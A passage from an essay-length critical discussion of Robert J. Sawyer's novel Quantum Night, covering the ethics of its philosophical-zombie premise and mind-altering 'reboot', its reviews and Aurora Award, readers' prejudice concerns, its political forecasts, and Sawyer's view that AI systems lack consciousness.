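The trolley case doesn't help Marchuk much, though, because he turns conscious people into zombies rather than sacrificing zombies to save conscious people. The more firmly one believes that a life's claim on others depends on consciousness, the worse that is.

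### If p-zeds feel pain but do not reflect

The professor who writes Examined Worlds was surprised that a novel so favorable to Singer gives little space to whether p-zeds might feel pain, as animals do. If they do, all seven billion people have mattered from the start. In one scene, Marchuk and a psychopath both run away from a fight while the psychopath's p-zed henchman refuses to stop. Another question in the *Reading Group Guide* is whether only p-zeds should be sent to war, since they make the best soldiers. The answer also depends on whether p-zeds feel pain, because sending them would be an atrocity if they do.

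Philosophers disagree about how much such a being would count. Singer holds that a given amount of pain matters equally whoever feels it. Chalmers thinks conscious thought matters a great deal too, and argues for this using "Vulcans", named after the *Star Trek* species. His Vulcans see, think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure or pain. They have no moral status under Singer's criterion, but Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive.

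In 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, the interviewer Robert Wiblin doubted that this intuition was reliable. People may be unable to imagine a thinking creature without unknowingly giving it some feelings, and they have other good reasons to dislike killing, such as the risk of retaliation. His co-host, Arden Koehler, replied that the same doubts apply to zombies, but she still found it much harder to accept killing five Vulcans than five zombies. Her reply weakens Wiblin's explanation, but people may still unknowingly give feelings to Vulcans more readily than to zombies.

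Chalmers tentatively suggests that any kind of consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. The philosopher Declan Smithies, who thinks only beings capable of pleasure or displeasure count morally, objects with the example of a blob on the ocean floor whose only experiences are occasional ones of brightness. It seems strange to owe the blob anything, and Chalmers admits he isn't sure. P-zeds who feel pain are an easier case, because Singer, Smithies and Chalmers would all agree that they count.

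On Chalmers's suggestion, if p-zeds have no conscious thoughts, the reboot would lower the two billion psychopaths from full to partial moral status and raise four billion p-zeds from partial to full. Nobody's experience would end, so the reboot would be much less like killing. But it would still take away two billion people's ability to think about their own lives.

### If moral status does not depend on consciousness

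Heather has a career and is fond of her brother, or at least behaves as if she is. A Kantian who bases moral status on acting for reasons may think that is enough for her to count. In *How to Count Animals* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that a being with goals and preferences could count morally even if it felt nothing. Chalmers allows that zombies may be intelligent and rational, and that these qualities might give them some moral status.

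Vulcans make this view harder for Chalmers to resist. If a Vulcan's wish to advance science matters even though fulfilling it brings no pleasure, why wouldn't the same wish matter in a zombie? Smithies avoids the problem by holding that neither Vulcans nor zombies count, since neither can feel pleasure or displeasure. Chalmers replies that things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only to a conscious being. This is reasonable, but he calls it speculative, and someone who doesn't already share the view has little reason to accept it.

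If p-zeds count as much as anyone, the reboot alters the minds of seven billion people rather than killing two billion and creating four billion. Marchuk would then have needed the p-zeds' permission as much as anyone else's.

### Consent and the threatened war

Marchuk asks almost nobody for consent. The unsigned *Quantum Night by Robert J. Sawyer* calls his plan morally unsound because it harms a huge number of people without their knowledge or consent, and asks what gives him the right "other than his own belief that he's right". McDowell adds that the plan is untested, since Marchuk has only a mathematical model and a few people whose states changed by accident. She also points out that he ignores his own teaching. In class he discusses the version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save the people on the track is to push a fat man in front of the trolley. He tells his students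 that people are right to hesitate, because they can't be sure it would work.

A utilitarian would reply that a nuclear war would also happen to people without their consent, and that there was no time for a referendum. Marchuk also gives up his own conscience, and Warkentin gives up his life. Neither can be suspected of selfishness, but their sacrifices don't show that the war was bad enough, or likely enough, to justify the harm.

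Suppose that p-zeds feel nothing and that new conscious people can't make up for the loss of existing ones. The reboot then ends two billion of the world's three billion conscious lives. Even if the war would have killed everybody, it would have to be more than two-thirds likely before the reboot saved more of those lives than it ended. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would change the calculation, but that again treats new lives as making up for lost ones. If p-zeds do have experiences, the reboot ends no lives except Warkentin's, and a far smaller risk of war could justify it. So, for anyone who rejects replaceability, the ending is easiest to defend if the characters are wrong about p-zeds.

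Marchuk also forgets what he told the jury about execution, that nobody can undo a mistake. A third reboot could have reversed this one, but Chen erases the research afterwards to protect herself.

Reviewers differ on how fairly the novel treats these moral questions. Paul Simpson, in *Sci-Fi Bulletin*, thought that Sawyer used his characters and *Star Trek* references to present the differing sides of the argument over utilitarianism. According to the unsigned review, Sawyer paid little attention to how rarely people agree about whose needs come first.

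### Socrates and the psychopaths

Marchuk's book quotes John Stuart Mill, utilitarianism's other founder, just before one of the passages that Dickerson makes him read. Mill says it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that the fool disagrees only because he knows just one side of the question. For Mill, the proper judges are those who know both kinds of life. Marchuk says Mill's key point is that humans can anticipate future happiness, but the quoted passage doesn't mention anticipation. Mill instead appeals to conscience, claiming that "no person of feeling and conscience would be selfish and base", even if convinced that the rascal was happier.

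The novel supplies judges who know both sides. Huron was a psychopath until a surgical anaesthetic rebooted her, then had a conscience for years, and is now a psychopath again. Chen has also lived with a conscience and without one. Both want to stay as they are. Huron hands Ryan over to Marchuk, the same child she had tried to protect from the reboot. (Another Goodreads reviewer complained that this contradicts an earlier assurance that new psychopaths would remember having had a conscience and behave accordingly.)

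Mill thought that people who know the better life and choose the worse have already lost the capacity for the better one, so their choice proves nothing. That would disqualify Huron, who remembers having a conscience but no longer has one. But it would also have disqualified her when she had a conscience, because she could then only remember being without one. If a judge must have both capacities at once, nobody in the novel qualifies, and Mill's test can't show that the four billion are better off for having a conscience, so Marchuk needs to argue from how they will treat other people.

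Marchuk's case is no better as evidence. While he is a psychopath, he decides to have an affair with Chen. Huron sees him as a threat and uses Warkentin's device to restore his conscience. Marchuk ends the novel convinced that he acted for the greater good.

Sawyer told SFFWorld that he is a "small-u utilitarian" and that Marchuk takes utilitarianism "way beyond what I would", but he didn't say where he would stop. He told Ward that the biggest mistake, in Nazi Germany and elsewhere, was to let evil people have power. That suggests a milder remedy, since keeping them out of office wouldn't require changing anybody's brain.

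## How the novel has been received since 2016

Most early professional reviewers liked the book. They wrote little about whether Marchuk was right to reboot the world, since that would have given away the ending. Three weeks before publication, a reviewer in the trade journal *Publishers Weekly* admired how Marchuk's utilitarian principles "struggle with his emotional impulses". The journal also gave the novel a star, which marks exceptional merit, according to Sawyer's blog post *Publishers Weekly gives Quantum Night a starred review* (2016).

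The *Review Excerpts* page on Sawyer's website has nearly forty quotations, all favourable. The *Winnipeg Free Press* critic welcomed "a return to classic Sawyer", and the *Toronto Star* critic thought Sawyer had made heady material accessible. Some of the people quoted have personal ties to the novel. Kevin Dutton wrote one of the books on its reading list, and Naheed Nenshi, then the mayor of Calgary, becomes prime minister of Canada in the story.

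Some of the full reviews are less enthusiastic than the excerpts on Sawyer's page. The Prince George Citizen's *Sawyer questions the nature of consciousness*, published the same day as the novel, calls it a "slow-burn thriller", and Sawyer's page quotes that description. The page omits the sentence just before it, that the book "isn't an action-packed page-turner", as well as a complaint that the novel is "almost self-consciously Canadian" and the rating of three stars out of four. Steve Fahnestalk was much more enthusiastic in Amazing Stories' *BOOK REVIEW* of April 2016. He wrote that the novel made him want to find out whether quantum superposition is a real force in neurology, and the excerpt includes this but leaves out his bracketed remark that, on the evidence so far, the answer is "not really".

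The most common literary complaint was that the novel explains too much. Terry Wood, reviewing it for *Andromeda Spaceways*, found it engaging but thought the scenes in Marchuk's classroom made it read at times like a lecture. Fahnestalk, however, thought Sawyer had done something rare by explaining a great deal without boring anyone.

Fahnestalk also predicted that the book would be a strong contender for the next year's Aurora Award, which it won. It beat five other nominees for best novel, including Guy Gavriel Kay's *Children of Earth and Sky* and Madeline Ashby's *Company Town*, according to *2017 Aurora Awards* (2017), a press release from the Canadian Science Fiction and Fantasy Association. The association's members choose the winners, and any Canadian citizen or permanent resident can join. At the same ceremony, in Halifax that September, Sawyer's Neanderthal Parallax trilogy won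 a special award for the best work of 2001 to 2010. The result is good evidence that Canadian fans like Sawyer, but weaker evidence about this novel in particular.

*Quantum Night* was also one of fifteen books on the 2017 longlist for Canada Reads, the CBC's annual contest in which celebrities argue for a book each. That year's question was "What is the one book Canadians need now?" (Open Book, *CBC Canada Reads Announces Ali Hassan as Host + Theme and Longlist*). The novel did not reach the final five, which included Ashby's novel and the eventual winner, André Alexis's *Fifteen Dogs*. *Canada Reads 2017 Shortlist* (Yakabuski, 2017) describes Alexis's book as the story of dogs to whom two Greek gods give human consciousness.

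Ordinary readers have mostly liked the novel too. Of the roughly 2,800 people who have rated it on Goodreads, 60 per cent gave it four or five stars and 14 per cent gave it one or two. The angriest Goodreads reviews are about the premise and what it encourages readers to think of other people.

### Readers and the top seventh

Many readers began sorting the people around them into the novel's categories. Joe Karpierz, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in September 2016, wrote that if you catch yourself at a stop light wondering whether the other drivers are p-zeds (philosophical zombies), "Sawyer has done his job." Another reader, Judy, was pleased to have a word for "all of those mindless followers".

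Smythe discusses the idea at more length than most in the 2022 post and the comments below it. The blogger doubts that Sawyer's physics is right but keeps returning to the p-zeds because they seem to explain so much about crowds and cults: "It's as if the world suddenly makes a lot more sense to me." Smythe had never understood why some people resist Nagel's essay about what it is like to be a bat, and wonders whether reactions to it might work as a test for p-zeds. No such test could detect a zombie in the philosophers' sense. This one would also have classed Daniel Dennett as a p-zed, though he had read Nagel with great care before disagreeing with him.

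One of Smythe's commenters, Matti Meikäläinen, found the same idea upsetting. Socrates taught that the unexamined life is not worth living, and Meikäläinen had always taken this as an ethical criticism that a person could answer by examining their life. In Sawyer's version, people who don't examine their lives are a different kind of being. Meikäläinen wrote that this would be disturbing even if it were true of only 1 per cent of humanity.

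Smythe's later comments are gentler than the novel. They suggest that consciousness might come in degrees. An anonymous blogger suspected the same in a favourable review from February 2017, also titled *Quantum Night by Robert J. Sawyer*. Smythe adds that intellect is more like height than fitness, so there is no point in accusing people of not trying. This is a kind thought, but intelligence is different from consciousness.

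Hardly any of these readers seem to have worried that they might be p-zeds themselves. The unsigned 2016 review *Quantum Night by Robert J. Sawyer* predicted this, suggesting that many people would accept the premise because they would be "delighted to know that they are special". Jacqie, a Goodreads reader, admitted making the same assumption but pointed out that "mathematically we can't all be" in the top group. Tim Hicks ended his lukewarm review by joking about it: "But then, as a Q3 like you, I'd think that, wouldn't I?"

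The odds are worse than Jacqie suggests. A reader who has experiences can rule out being a p-zed, at least if p-zeds have none. But two out of three conscious people in the novel are psychopaths, so readers who accept its figures should start from odds of two to one that they are psychopaths too. They might point to their own guilty feelings as evidence of a conscience. But they can't feel anyone else's guilt, and it would be unfair to treat that as evidence that other people lack a conscience.

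Psychologists have found the same unfairness in how people judge conformity. In 2007 Emily Pronin, Jonah Berger and Sarah Molouki reported that people thought others conformed more than they did themselves, on matters from shopping to politics. People judged others by their behaviour, but judged themselves by looking inward, where they found no feeling of having followed anyone and concluded that they hadn't. The premise is probably so persuasive because people feel they are making up their own minds, while everyone else seems to be following the crowd.

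### The charge of prejudice

Luke Burrage, who hosts a podcast of science-fiction reviews, wrote on Goodreads in April 2016 that he would have given the book 0.1 stars if the site had let him. He quoted readers who had enjoyed it, including one who now couldn't help labelling people as "p-zeds, psychos, and quicks". Burrage objected to this habit, which Karpierz had praised, and sarcastically congratulated Sawyer on inventing "a new form of racism".

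Burrage has a point, although "racism" isn't quite the right word, because the three states have nothing to do with ancestry and Sawyer plainly detests racism. A reader who takes the p-zeds seriously has a reason to doubt that most people alive feel pain, and racists have often told themselves that other people feel less. In 2016 Kelly Hoffman and colleagues found that about half of a sample of white American medical students and residents at least partly believed false claims about Black people's bodies, such as that they have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's.

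McDowell made a similar complaint in her Goodreads review, that nobody needs another book in which it is safe to dehumanise the majority. She looked through the acknowledgements and the reading list for a statement that Sawyer doesn't believe this about real people, and didn't find one. He has since come close to making one, telling Slaughter that the unconscious four-sevenths are the novel's "conceit", which suggests an invention. But he also told Johnson that the vast majority of people in the real world are easily led, and that this has been the downfall of civilisation "over and over again". He seems to have a low opinion of most people, even if he doesn't believe they lack consciousness.

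The best defence of the novel is that its characters see how their discovery could be misused. Warkentin and Adler kept Project Lucidity's results secret partly because they feared that people would use them to justify discrimination, though they had also signed a non-disclosure agreement and damaged a student's brain. Marchuk, Huron and Chen later keep quiet too. Smythe explains that they don't want to draw a hard physical line through humanity, and a Goodreads reader who disliked the book says they fear the finding would be used to justify slavery and genocide. The philosophy professor at Examined Worlds thought the charge of prejudice might be justified, but gave Sawyer credit for making his characters struggle with it.

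This answers the claim that Sawyer never thought about prejudice, but it doesn't show that his characters are free of it. They worry about what others would do with the finding, but they go on believing it, and Chen leaves her boyfriend when the beam identifies him as a p-zed. The professor also noticed "a degree of condescension and elitism" when the characters blame p-zeds for every sort of stupidity. Another Goodreads reviewer, Luke, had no artistic objection to the book's elitist ideas, because they follow from the premise, but he found the characters' response to them, and by extension Sawyer's, morally questionable.

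Jacqie considered the more generous reading that Sawyer wants his audience to see through Marchuk, but suspected that Sawyer thinks Marchuk is a hero. Jacqie was partly wrong about the ethics, since Sawyer has said that Marchuk takes utilitarianism further than he would, but Sawyer does sound very like Marchuk when he discusses the followers in interviews. Reviewers and readers have made most of these arguments, and the professor's blog post is a rare contribution from an academic philosopher.

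### Followers and presidents

Sawyer meant the novel as a political warning. In 2017 he told Ward that it was about the rise of a far-right authoritarian president and that nobody had listened. He said he had expected such a president one election after the one Donald Trump won. He told SciFi Fantasy Network that it was a prediction he "did not want to see come true". He had watched the Republican Party drift to the right for years, and thought Sarah Palin's 2008 vice-presidential campaign had set the pattern. He imagined an electorate in which most voters are zombies to explain why such a president would have followers.

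Some readers connected the novel to Trump's supporters before he had won the nomination. "Finally, the Trump-Followers phenomenon explained!" wrote Simone on Goodreads in March 2016. But the novel's figures can't apply only to his supporters. Trump won 46 per cent of the vote that November. If 57 per cent of voters were p-zeds, then even if every Trump voter was one, at least a fifth of the people who voted for somebody else were too. The premise also doesn't explain why followers would choose one leader over another, which an explanation of an election needs to do.

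Sawyer's reading list includes research on political followers, such as *The Authoritarians* by Bob Altemeyer, a psychologist at Marchuk's university. Altemeyer spent decades measuring how readily people submit to established authorities and turn on those whom the authorities condemn. People's scores on his scale vary by degree, and he found that students' scores tended to fall during their years at university. He also thought that much of the hostility came from fear of a dangerous world, which p-zeds couldn't feel because they have no experiences. If education can change followers, a synchrotron isn't needed to do it.

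Reviewers disagreed about whether the politics were plausible. The critic at *Publishers Weekly* found them "uncomfortably close to present-day fears". Binkley, who otherwise enjoyed the book and compared Carroway to Trump, thought the attempt at a political thriller "falls flat". The unsigned 2016 reviewer, who expected to share most of Sawyer's political views, found parts of the novel "too silly to take seriously" and suspected him of exaggerating Canada's importance. Charles, on Goodreads in 2019, objected that the other branches of the American government would stop a president from acting so quickly on his own.

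Some of the novel's politics look less silly now. In the novel, *Roe v. Wade* has been overturned by 2020, and the Supreme Court did overturn it in 2022. In January 2025 Trump said he would use "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States, though he ruled out using the military. Other details have dated, as Wood warned they would: Nenshi, the novel's prime minister, has never held that office. Even an accurate forecast about presidents would not be evidence for p-zeds, because Sawyer based his on watching the Republican Party, which anyone could have done without a theory of consciousness.

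Other readers didn't want politics in the book. Grumpus, a Goodreads reviewer, charted his enjoyment at every tenth of the novel and blamed the digs at US presidents for a dip near the end. Sawyer told Ward that he did not intend to leave politics out, since every issue in science and technology is ultimately political, and that people who object can read somebody else's books.

### Sawyer on machines

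Sawyer denies consciousness to computers as well as to his p-zeds. In 2017 he told Slaughter that the AI systems of the day, such as IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri, had none. He argued that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm, could do everything they did, and cited Penrose's view that no such machine can simulate self-reflection. Penrose's case rests on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose thinks mathematicians can see that the statement is true, and concludes that their minds can't be running on such rules. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about their own reasoning. A commenter under the interview fairly objected that Penrose has an argument, not a proof. Sawyer returned to the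 subject in July 2022 on the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You, in a conversation that covered zombies, how to know whether an AI is conscious, and the engineer Blake Lemoine's claims about Google's chatbot LaMDA. He discussed AI's "disappointing and negative effects", along with psychopathic demagogues and their blind followers, in *Robert J. Sawyer on Quantum Consciousness in 'Quantum Night'*, a 4 January 2025 episode of the podcast The Science in The Fiction.
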